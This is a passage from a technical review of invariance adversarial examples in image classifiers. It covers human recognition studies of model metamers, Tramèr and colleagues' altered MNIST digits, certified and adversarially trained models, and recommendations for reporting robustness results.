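The 2018 definition by Jacobsen and colleagues has no garbage class, so it doesn't settle the last case. If a panel of people replaces the oracle and must pick one of 16 classes, random guesses about pure noise will differ from the reference class 15 times out of 16. The noise would then count as an invariance adversarial example only because the panel couldn't answer "none of these".

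### A recognition test with 16 categories

Feather and colleagues tested image metamers on 270 people in 12 online experiments. In each trial, the participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then visual noise for 300 milliseconds, and then clicked one of 16 category icons, such as a bear, a clock or a truck. The images were the 400 photographs from the previous section, 25 for each category, and metamers made from them. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

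Participants first had to get at least 7 of 12 practice images right, the lowest score among 16 people who had seen the same images in the laboratory. The main experiment also included 16 trials that showed one of the icons, and the analysis left out anyone who got more than one of these wrong. Of the 417 people who took the practice test, 270 remained. This selection favours attentive people, so low scores on the metamers are less likely to be due to inattention.

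In the first visual experiment, 22 participants saw metamers from five standard ImageNet networks. Participants recognised fewer metamers from the late layers than from the early ones, and their accuracy for the late layers was close to chance (1 in 16). The networks classified these metamers as reliably as the original photographs.

People's recognition of the metamers also fell for five networks trained on larger datasets (21 participants) and for networks trained on photographs without labels. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognise. In a similar experiment with sounds, 20 participants tried to identify spoken words from a list of 793 and did much worse on metamers from late layers.

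Without a "none of these" option, some correct answers are guesses. If people recognise a share k of the images and guess at random on the rest, the expected score is

k + (1 − k)/16.

A score of 50% then corresponds to recognising about 47% of the images. The true share may be lower, because people can rule out some categories without recognising a distorted image. A blue background, for example, makes an aeroplane or a boat more likely than an oven. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice inflates scores for distorted images.

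The forced choice also makes it hard to tell whether people saw another class or nothing recognizable, since both produce wrong answers. The pattern of errors offers a clue, because if metamers of birds tended to look like dogs, participants would repeatedly choose "dog" for them. Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in the answers for late layers. One bird metamer could still have looked like a dog to everyone and another like a car, since grouping the answers by category could hide such errors. But many of the images looked like noise, so in most cases people probably saw nothing they could name.

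Participants recognised nearly 90% of ordinary photographs shown for the same time, so the short viewing time isn't the main reason the metamers were hard to recognise, though it could have made some of them harder. A researcher who wants the panel to supply an image's true class has no reason to limit how long people look.

### Why an unrecognisable match matters

If a network ignored only what people ignore when they recognise objects, any image with the same activations as a photograph of a bird at some layer would also look like a bird to people. An image of noise with those activations therefore shows that the network ignores differences that people rely on. This argument requires only that people don't see a bird, so they could see a dog or nothing at all.

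Such an image doesn't meet the bounded definition because people would assign it to the garbage class and because it is usually far from the reference image. For example, if a photograph's pixel values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, its L2 distance from a plain grey image of 224 by 224 pixels is roughly 97. Feather and colleagues used an L2 bound of 3 to test the networks' robustness.

The search also began with noise, a poor starting point for finding a recognisable image of another class. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a search starting from a photograph of a dog would succeed.

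People might have invariances of their own that other people or networks don't share. If so, unrecognisable metamers could be common to all recognition systems and wouldn't reveal a fault specific to networks. Researchers can't test this directly because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal responses, which nobody has for a human brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changing a network's training or design can greatly reduce the problem, so it isn't inevitable in a recognition system. That is a good reason to keep trying to improve networks, but it doesn't show that people are free of such invariances.

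Passing the recognition test is weak evidence that a network processes images as people do. A network that returned its input unchanged would pass, since its only metamer would be the photograph itself. Similarly, early layers pass because their metamers closely resemble the originals. Passing is more interesting when a late layer's metamer looks clearly different from the photograph but people still recognise the object.

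### Metamers of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision model that Feather and colleagues tried. They compared adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and AlexNet with standard ones, using 20 participants for each architecture. Training control models on random perturbations of the same size didn't give the same benefit. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less often than ordinary photographs.

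Across 26 vision models, more robust models tended to have more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained models and all the others. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a moderate relationship could easily go undetected with so few models.

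Two modified versions of AlexNet give clearer evidence that robustness isn't enough to make a model's metamers recognisable to people. One smooths its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex, where the brain first processes images. They were about equally robust to small perturbations, but people recognised the first model's metamers much more often. The difference was mainly in the middle layers and was small in the final ones.

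Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard AlexNet. People then recognised more of the metamers, though still fewer than with adversarial training. The researchers normally avoid such penalties because an image may look natural due to the penalty rather than the network. This objection doesn't apply to a search for invariance adversarial examples, because an image only has to match the chosen outputs and be seen by people as a different class, however it was found.

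### Building bounded examples on MNIST

Finding an image that stays within a perturbation bound but that people place in another class takes a different kind of search. Tramèr and colleagues did this for handwritten digits by looking for the smallest change that would make people see a different digit. They used no classifier in the search and only afterwards checked which classifiers kept their original prediction, so one set of human labels could be used to test many models.

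Their automated L0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example, it is a 3.
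3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range.
4. Sort the marked pixels into clusters, and apply every possible combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates, including the unchanged image.
5. Use an image generator trained on digits to score how likely each candidate is as an example of the new digit, and choose a candidate by its score.

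Step 2 assumes that a slightly rotated or resized 3 is still a 3. Tramèr and colleagues had people check this and dropped any candidates for which it was false.

The clustering matters because many differences between the two images have nothing to do with the class. Opening the loops on the left may be enough to turn an 8 into a 3. The aligned 3 may also have a longer tail, but copying it would change more pixels without helping to change the class. Choosing among the combinations halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, or about 3.3%.

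The L∞ attack can change every pixel, but only by a limited amount. Tramèr and colleagues chose target digits they had found convincing, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original was a 1. They aligned the target digit as before, then moved the original image as close to it as the limit allowed.

The bound makes such a difference because it limits how far each pixel can change. Let 0 be black and 1 white. With a bound of 0.3, a white stroke that should disappear can fall only to 0.7, and a new stroke can rise only to 0.3, so the old stroke is still much brighter than the new one. With a bound of 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2.

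They also made examples by hand. Using an image editor that enforced the bound, one researcher altered 50 random test digits until each looked like a different digit.

### What 40 people saw

Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to classify 100 digits each. Half of the digits were unmodified, and the rest were a random selection of the altered ones. An attack on an image succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a digit and it wasn't the original one. The paper gives these success rates:

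| Attack | Share of images that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified digits) | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ with bound 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ with bound 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ with bound 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ with bound 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits used as a baseline, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Careless labelling therefore can't explain the changes.

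At a bound of 0.3, the difference between 21% and 26% could be due to chance, since the hand-made set had only about 50 images. At 0.4, hand editing was clearly better, so the automated attack's 37% is much too low an estimate of how many digits are vulnerable. A person can decide which strokes matter and use the allowed change on them, while the algorithm has to imitate an existing digit.

Some of the reported rates may be slightly too high for the 70% rule. Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper appears to describe the same labelling study. Its text gives 48% for the L0 attack and 14% for the L∞ attack at 0.3 under this rule, but its table gives 55% and 21%. The higher figures may come from a plurality rule, under which the most common answer wins even if few people choose it. Both papers use the plurality answer to select images for testing classifiers.

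The choice of rule matters most for images that people can't read. If seven people guess at random among ten digits, at least five will agree less than 0.2% of the time, so the 70% rule almost never counts the image as changed. Under the plurality rule, the winning digit will differ from the original about nine times out of ten. A strict agreement rule can therefore partly substitute for a "none of these" option.

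The agreement rule doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from images that don't look like digits. In the 2019 account of the L∞ attack at 0.3, people saw a different class in 14 images, saw the original class in 74 and reached no consensus on the remaining 12. Some of those 12 might have looked halfway between a 4 and a 9, and others might not have looked like digits at all.

A 70% majority is also less reliable when each image gets few labels. Forty people labelling 50 altered digits each gives 2,000 labels. Some of these must have gone to the hand-made images, so the 300 automated images received fewer than seven each on average. With seven labels, an image passes if at least five people agree. If 60% of all people would give an image the new label, it should fail, but a random group of seven would pass it about 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for a group of 40. Some images that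 should pass will also fail, which partly offsets this error in the overall rate, but the verdict on any single image is still uncertain.

### Labelling larger images

The nearest-image method works on MNIST because digits are simple, centred shapes on a plain background. For photographs, the nearest image of another class in pixel distance may resemble the original in little more than overall colour. Tramèr and colleagues suggest another method, based on work by Tsipras and colleagues. They used a model robust to very small L∞ perturbations to turn CIFAR-10 images gradually into images of other classes, changing no pixel value by more than 32/255.

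Other studies suggest that smaller changes can affect what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. They also cite Co and colleagues, who used a change of 16/255 to make a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes, but someone might reasonably call the altered photograph a cat, a curtain or a picture of a cat on a curtain. The outcome of a check on photographs can therefore depend on how the question is worded.

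The number of categories can also affect the result. Feather and colleagues used 16 categories, so people could do the task without special knowledge, but categories this broad would miss a change from one dog breed to another. A study with all 1,000 classes would mostly test people's knowledge of dog breeds.

A study of matching images could combine the strengths of both protocols:

- Let people say that they can't name anything in the image, then ask for their best guess anyway. The first answer identifies the garbage class, and the guess reveals any remaining traces of an object.
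- Have the panel label the reference image too. The definition compares two human labels, and people don't always agree with the dataset's label.
- Show each person only one of the related images, and include ordinary photographs and easy checks for attention.
- Choose the agreement rule in advance and report the number of labels for each image.

### Using other networks in place of people

Human labels cost money, so other networks could judge the images instead. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each vision model's metamers to the other models. The other models generally failed to recognise metamers made from late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Both people and the other models did better on metamers from adversarially trained models.

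Across 219 layers of the vision models, average recognition by other networks correlated strongly with human recognition. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of a network's invariance is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of it. They suggest screening new models cheaply with other networks before testing them on people.

This is a sensible use, but the correlation is between averages over many images. Recognition by people and by the networks tends to fall from early layers to late ones, which alone would produce a strong correlation. The correlation doesn't show that the networks agree with people about a particular image.

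Standard classifiers also handle unnameable images poorly because they always return a class. Low confidence doesn't reliably identify these images, since Salvatore and colleagues found that a standard network can be confident about images that look like noise. If several networks no longer predict the reference class, the image has probably lost something important, but people still have to judge whether it now shows another object or nothing recognizable.

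*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* relies on other networks for its main results. It searches for one image that matches a photograph's activations in several networks. The idea is that the networks are insensitive to different changes in an image, so an image that matches the photograph in all of them should keep more of what matters for recognition.

The ensemble paper measures success by the share of about 25 other networks that give the metamer the expected class. For metamers from layers about 80% of the way through the networks, this share averaged 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of the researchers' earlier experiments. Ensembles of convolutional networks did well, with or without adversarial training. Ensembles of standard vision transformers did not produce natural-looking or recognisable images.

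Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. The researchers note that small changes to an image can mislead these networks while people still see clearly what it shows. A low score may therefore reflect the networks' weaknesses. The paper describes metamers from convolutional networks as more "human-like", but it bases this on network scores, image measures and examples, not tests on people.

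Making an image match the reference in several networks usually makes the reference object visible again, but an invariance adversarial example has to look like a different class to people. Matching several networks could still be useful as a harder test. If an image matches a goose photograph in four networks and a panel sees a dog, the four networks share the fault, which a match in one network couldn't show.

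### Similarity scores and searches guided by people

Measures such as SSIM and LPIPS compare two images without identifying what either one shows. Mirroring a photograph can greatly change its SSIM score without changing the object, while changing about 25 pixels can turn an 8 into a 3. A poor similarity score against the reference image is therefore no evidence that people see a different class.

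A near-perfect score relative to the destination image is much more useful. For example, the images that Balasubramanian and colleagues made for a standard ResNet-50 were almost identical to photographs whose classes were already known. If the photograph looks like a dog, such an image will too, and a small check with people is enough to confirm this. A worse score is less able to replace a panel of people. Tramèr and colleagues' proof about aligned distances implies that no measure can solve the problem completely without also solving the classification task.

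*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, August 2026) directly compares these measures with human vision. The study altered photographs step by step, using people's answers to set the size of the next change. Each change shifted the texture statistics of one of three layers in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. New images were generated during the experiment, each with 50 steps of gradient descent.

In an ABX task, eight participants saw the original and the altered image one after the other, then a third image identical to one of them, and said which one it matched. The alteration became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. Its size settles where participants have a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row, so each answer is correct with probability √0.5, or about 70.7%. Each participant completed 1,350 trials, 25 for each of 54 combinations of layer,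 direction of change and position on the screen.

At this threshold, people find all the altered images about equally hard to tell from their originals, so a similarity measure that tracked human vision should give them about the same score. But SSIM, LPIPS and a related measure called DISTS all scored images altered through the first layer as less similar to their originals than images altered through the later layers. A fixed cutoff on any of these measures would accept some changes and reject others that people notice equally well.

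The experiment is a limited test of these measures. It included only eight people, and the images appeared 4 to 12 degrees away from where participants were looking, where vision is less sharp. Kamao and colleagues also draw a different conclusion from the scores, that the network's first layer is less well aligned with human vision than its later layers.

People can also tell two images apart without putting them in different classes, as with two photographs of the same dog. MAME doesn't produce images that match for the network either, since every step is designed to change the network's activations. At the threshold, the activations differ but people can barely see a difference between the images, which is closer to a sensitivity adversarial example than to an invariance one.

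The same approach could still help find invariance adversarial examples. Kamao and colleagues say that it works with any kind of feedback as long as the computer can produce images fast enough, and that people usually judge categories faster than appearance. A researcher could start from a goose photograph, allow only changes that keep the classifier's outputs fixed, and ask people after each step what they see. The search would stop when most of them agreed on another animal. Kamao and colleagues tested only the ABX task, so we don't yet know whether people's answers could guide such a search efficiently.

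## Scoring adversarially trained and certified models

Once people have labelled a set of altered images, a researcher can use the set to score any classifier. The score depends on which label counts as correct. If an altered 8 now looks like a 3, a classifier that still predicts "8" is right by the original label but wrong by the label people gave the altered image. Robustness tests normally use the original label because they assume that no change within the perturbation bound affects what people see.

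### A certified model with two scores

A certified model comes with a proof that, for particular images, no change within a stated bound can alter its prediction. One way to prove this is to calculate the range of values each part of the network can take. Suppose a two-pixel image is (0.9, 0.1) and the gap between the top two logits is 3x₁ − x₂. If each pixel can change by up to 0.4 and must stay between 0 and 1, x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ is at most 0.5. The gap is then at least 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the prediction can't change. The calculation takes no account of what the changed image looks like.

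Tramèr and colleagues tested a model by Zhang and colleagues that is certified to classify 87% of MNIST test images correctly under L∞ changes of up to 0.4. They used digits they had altered within that bound.

| Images | Matches the original label | Matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automated examples | 96% | 63% |
| 50 hand-made examples | not given | 12% |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%.)

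The model kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automated examples, which is better than its guarantee, but it disagreed with the human labels on 37. It therefore kept the original label on at least 33 images where people saw a different digit, so most of its errors by the human labels must be invariance failures.

On the hand-made examples, the model was about as accurate as random guessing among ten digits. This score measures accuracy under a determined attack, not how often such images occur.

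The proof is still correct, and it helps establish the failure. If an image has a certified prediction, any change within the bound that makes people see another digit produces an invariance adversarial example. Hand editing changed the digit people saw in 88% of the images tried. If that rate and the 87% certified rate both hold for the whole test set, at least 75% of test images have a certified prediction and can be turned into another digit within the bound.

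### When the original label counts against a model

Scoring against the original label can also make a model look less robust than it is. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual bound of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong. They called an image valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

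By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280, the model and most of the people chose the same class, which differed from the original label. These images are neither sensitivity nor invariance failures, because the prediction and the class people saw changed together. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's accuracy to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues did not have people label the other 7,371 attacked images, on which the model had kept the correct original label. Any invariance adversarial examples would be in that group. They therefore corrected the score for answers wrongly counted as errors, but not for answers wrongly counted as correct.

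### Comparing models on the MNIST examples

Tramèr and colleagues also compared six models on the altered digits whose most common human label differed from the original. The table gives the share of these images on which each model agreed with the human label. It leaves out changes that a defence wasn't designed to resist, which removes one model entirely.

| Model | L0 | L∞ 0.3 | L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
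| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | – | – |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | – | 0% | – |

ABS ("analysis by synthesis") learns a generator for each digit and picks the digit whose generator best reproduces the image. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. L0 Sparse uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. All the models agreed with people on 99% of unmodified digits.

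In ordinary robustness tests, the ranking for L∞ changes is nearly reversed. At a bound of 0.3, the undefended model had 0% accuracy on the original labels, ABS 8%, Binary-ABS 77% and the adversarially trained model 92%. The pattern is less consistent for L0 changes. Binary-ABS was more robust than L0 Sparse when an attack could change 25 pixels (63% against 45%), but it agreed with people more often on the invariance examples.

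The models agreed with people more often at the larger L∞ bound. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a smaller change is less likely to alter a model's prediction, so one that still changes what people see is a stronger invariance example.

The L∞ 0.3 column is probably based on only 21 images. A model that agreed with people 13% of the time in the long run would score 0% on 21 images about one time in twenty.

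The claim that every defended model does worse than an undefended one also depends on which undefended model is used. In the earlier version of this study by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline scored 54% on the L0 examples and 0% on the L∞ ones, no better than the defended model ABS, which scored 58% and 0%.

A fairer comparison keeps the architecture fixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture with L∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the bound grew. Even training with bounds below 0.1 made the model more vulnerable to invariance examples. The model trained at 0.2 gained almost no robustness to ordinary attacks at 0.3, where its accuracy was only 6%, but it did worse than the undefended model on invariance examples of 0.3 and above.

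### Why the published rates don't combine

The L0 attack changed what people saw in 55% of images, and the undefended model disagreed with people on 20% of the changed images. Multiplying these rates gives only a rough estimate, 11%, of how often the attack defeats this model, because the paper's stated rules define a changed image differently for each rate. The 55% success rate requires 70% agreement on a new digit, while the model scores require only a new most common label.

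Suppose 40 of 100 images have a new most common label, but only 30 reach 70% agreement. A model that disagrees with people on half of the 40 gets 20% of the 100 images wrong, but multiplying 30% by one half gives 15%.

Two details suggest that the published success rates may not follow the 70% rule. The L0 counts (55 images with a new digit, 34 with the original digit and 18 with no consensus) add up to 107, but replacing the 55 with the earlier paper's 48 gives 100. Jacobsen and colleagues also say that one model got exactly one of the L∞ images right and list this as 5%, which fits 21 images but not the 14 that reached 70% agreement.

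Multiplying is valid if the success rates also use the most common label. Tramèr and colleagues published the images with their human labels, so readers can compute a combined rate directly.

Such a rate would still measure all disagreement with people, not only invariance failures. If an 8 now looks like a 3, a model that answers "8" and a model that answers "5" both disagree with people, but only the first has kept its prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the wrong answers in their table were the original label, while the later paper reports only that the model missed the new label. A complete score would show how often the model chose the original label, the new human label and any other label.

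### Why a fixed distance causes a conflict

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the two kinds of robustness conflict when the distance used to limit changes isn't aligned with the oracle. Suppose people label a two-pixel image only by whether its first pixel is brighter than 0.5. The image (0.4, 0.1) is then just over 0.1 from the nearest image of the other class, but 0.8 from (0.4, 0.9), which belongs to its own class.

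- A model that keeps its prediction constant up to a distance of 0.1 may still misclassify (0.4, 0.9).
- A model that keeps it constant up to 0.8 must put (0.9, 0.1) in the same class as (0.4, 0.1), although people see a different class.

The large bound guarantees the invariance failure, while the small bound only allows the sensitivity failure. A classifier that uses only the first pixel avoids both failures. The argument therefore applies to training with a single fixed distance, and doesn't prove that every classifier must trade one failure for the other.

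Jacobsen and colleagues give an example similar to the goldfinch and the pineapple. Replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry changed the image by an L2 distance of 23.2, less than the 24.3 of a nearly invisible perturbation. They acknowledge that the altered photograph is ambiguous.

*Training Image Derivatives* (2023) describes the same conflict with gradients. Let N be a network's output and O the true output, both smooth functions of the image. Removing the component of ∇O along ∇N, the same projection as in Level Set Traversal, gives a direction that changes O but, to first order, leaves N constant. For example, if ∇N = (1, 0) and ∇O = (1, 1), the direction is (0, 1). Swapping N and O gives (0.5, −0.5), which changes the network's output but, to first order, not the true output. If the two gradients are equal, both directions vanish and there is no trade-off. Human raters can't supply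 ∇O, so this explains the conflict but isn't a practical attack on photographs.

The argument about distances also doesn't explain why the model trained with a bound of 0.2 was unusually vulnerable to invariance examples at 0.3 and above, since that training doesn't require a model to ignore changes larger than 0.2.

### Overly robust features

The MNIST models do well on ordinary test images even though they ignore meaningful changes. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the labels in a dataset and change little under large perturbations but aren't what people use to recognise the class. The number of bright pixels may be one such feature. It shouldn't generally help predict whether a digit is an 8, but it is fairly predictive in MNIST. It also barely changes under perturbations of 0.4, because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white.

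They illustrate the idea with an artificial task that has two equally common classes, z = −1 and z = +1. Each input has d + 2 features:

- x₁ is z/2, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Each of the remaining d features is random, with an average of z/√d and a spread that grows with k.

For inputs in general, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ equals z only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. Datasets tend to leave out unusual inputs. The task represents this with a k only slightly larger than 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ equals z about 95.5% of the time.

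A classifier that uses only x₂ is then about 95.5% accurate, apart from labelling mistakes in the data. No change smaller than 1 can affect its prediction, because x₂ is always −1 or +1. But x₁ is always −0.5 or +0.5, so a change slightly larger than 0.5 flips the true label. With a bound of 0.99, every input the classifier gets right has an invariance adversarial example. Training for robustness at this bound favours x₂ over x₁, because an attacker can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂.

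Standard training has the opposite problem. The most accurate classifier on this data gives a small weight to each of the many weak features. If there are 10,000 of them, each with a weight of 0.01, shifting every feature by 0.02 changes the classifier's total by 2. This can reverse the prediction without changing the true label.

The evidence that MNIST contains overly robust features is indirect but strong. The certified model keeps its correct predictions under changes of up to 0.4, and changes that large can often alter the digit people see. The model must therefore be using something in the images that predicts the original label and survives those changes.

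### Rotating and shifting the training digits

In the artificial task, randomising every feature except x₁ during training would force the classifier to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by training models against an attack that slightly rotated and shifted each digit before adding L∞ noise. For each training image, they sampled ten rotations and shifts, ran 40 attack steps on each result, and kept the strongest attack.

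Accuracy by the original labels fell as the noise bound grew. Some of this drop is desirable, because some of the attacked digits no longer look like the original. On the L∞ 0.4 invariance examples, models trained this way agreed with people more often than models trained with noise alone. But those trained with large bounds still did worse than the undefended model.

The algorithm that made the test images also rotated and shifted digits to find similar ones of another class. The training therefore suited this test well, and its benefit might be smaller for invariance examples made another way.

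### Training against both failures

Ordinary adversarial training labels every attacked image with its original class. If an attack makes a frog look like a deer, the model is still trained to classify the image as a frog. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks used in training do produce invalid images, which no longer match their original labels.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to avoid this on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16/255, where some changes alter what people see and others don't. Raising the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 in standard adversarial training reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 81.12% to 64.93%. In the later part of training, their method alternates between two kinds of attack:

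- One attack keeps the image similar to the original according to LPIPS, and the model learns to keep its prediction.
- The other has no similarity requirement. The model learns to give a mixture of its predictions for the original image and for a strongly altered version.

The second step uses the model's own prediction in place of a human label. With a ResNet-18, the method reached 80.24% accuracy on unmodified images and 29.56% under attacks at 16/255 that tend to preserve the class people see. The best earlier method reached 80.47% and 27.20%.

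When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the similarity requirement and the mixed target, accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.73% to 24.93%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell to 77.16%. The simplified version therefore looks more robust when scored against the original labels, but nobody labelled the attacked images, so some of the extra "correct" answers could be invariance failures.

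In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues made 500 altered MNIST digits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. Using the human labels, they trained a small convolutional network on these images and on ordinary attacks, either one after the other or together. The last column gives agreement with human labels on hand-made digits from the earlier study.

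| Training | Unmodified digits | L∞ 0.3 attack | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Standard, then invariance examples | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary attacks, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with training on ordinary attacks alone, combining the two gained 13.1 percentage points on the invariance examples and lost 9.9 on the ordinary attack. The combination is a better compromise, but no method beat standard training on the invariance examples. If a share ψ of all attacks are invariance attacks, the combined model's overall accuracy is 71ψ + 79(1 − ψ) per cent. The other models score lower when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90.

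Stopping the combined training after 923 iterations gave scores of 87% on the ordinary attack and 76% on the invariance examples. The scores fluctuated during training, so this result needs confirmation on new test images. Rauter and colleagues describe the invariance test set as 100 images, but a score like 57.9% is impossible on 100 images unless it averages several runs.

The source of the labels mattered a great deal. Training the standard model on the 500 images with labels from the algorithm instead of from people reduced its accuracy on unmodified digits to 7.9%. Rauter and colleagues describe the algorithm's label as that of the "starting input". If this means the digit before alteration, these labels taught the model to make the mistake that the training was meant to prevent.

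### Why adversarially trained features are hard to match

These results seem to conflict with those of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that an image could hardly match a reference image's features in an adversarially trained network without also resembling that image. However, their experiments differ from the MNIST tests in several ways.

| | Feature matching on photographs | Altered MNIST digits |
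|---|---|---|
| Output compared | 2,048 features | Predicted class |
| Limit on the change | None in practice, or a limit around the starting image | A few dozen pixels, or L∞ 0.3 or 0.4, around the reference image |
| Evidence of what the result looks like | Example images | Labels from 40 people |

Matching 2,048 features is much harder than keeping one predicted class. Engstrom and colleagues matched the layer before the logits, though Tramèr and colleagues describe this earlier result as a match on logits. Engstrom and colleagues' main experiments sorted photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds, so the features could change in at least 2,039 independent directions without affecting any of the nine logits. Two different-looking images might therefore have the same logits even if they can't have the same features.

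A network's features can therefore change without changing its prediction. Suppose a feature's value rises from 1 to 3 as the loops of an 8 open to form the digit 3, but the network predicts "8" whenever that value is below 4. The network then predicts "8" for both images, even though the feature distinguishes them.

The limits on the search also differ. In the free searches, Engstrom and colleagues allowed an L2 change of up to 1,000, more than twice the largest possible distance between two valid 224 by 224 pixel images. Their results show what the search tends to find when it can change the image freely. The MNIST examples stay close to the reference image, where adversarial training teaches the model to keep its prediction.

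The training perturbations were also very different. The photograph models trained on L2 changes of up to 3, which is about 2/255 per colour value if the change is spread evenly. Engstrom and colleagues argue that adversarial training encourages a network to use features similar to the ones people use, provided people ignore the training perturbations. That condition is reasonable for their photographs but fails for many MNIST digits with perturbations of 0.4.

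The evidence about appearance is weaker for the photographs, since Engstrom and colleagues did not ask a panel to label the results. Feather and colleagues' experiments support Engstrom and colleagues' findings, because people found metamers of adversarially trained networks easier to recognise. Balasubramanian and colleagues' level-set results are also compatible with those findings, because holding one confidence fixed constrains an image far less than matching all the features.

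Adversarial training can therefore make a model's features more like human perception and also make its predictions too constant near a reference image. Neither study tested both effects on the same model. A direct test would compare the features of the adversarially trained MNIST models before and after each image change that altered what people saw.

### What to report

Rauter and colleagues recommend that papers on defences report robustness to invariance examples as well as to ordinary attacks. On the spheres problem, either test alone would have missed some of the classifier's failures. When Jacobsen and colleagues required every attacked point to end on one of the two spheres, ordinary attacks succeeded only on points from the outer sphere, and invariance attacks only on points from the inner one.

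For the results to be comparable, a report should state:

- The output matched, whether a hidden layer, all the logits, all the confidences, one confidence or only the predicted class.
- The tolerance for a match and the residual of the finished image, measured after clipping and rounding. A test that compares only predicted classes doesn't need a tolerance.
- The bound on the change, including the norm and whether the limit is centred on the reference image or the starting image.
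- The labelling rule, including the number of people per image, the answers they could choose from, the agreement required, and whether the final score uses the original or the human label.
- The denominator, meaning the number of images behind each percentage and whether it includes all attempts or only those that changed what people saw. If the report gives results by class, it should also give each class's size and the model's accuracy before the attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) warns that a low attack success rate doesn't establish robustness for a class that is rare or that the model barely recognises anyway.
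- The failed searches, with separate counts for searches that never matched the target, matches in which people still saw the original class, and matches in which they saw nothing they could name. Without these counts, a reader can't tell whether five convincing examples came from five attempts or five thousand.
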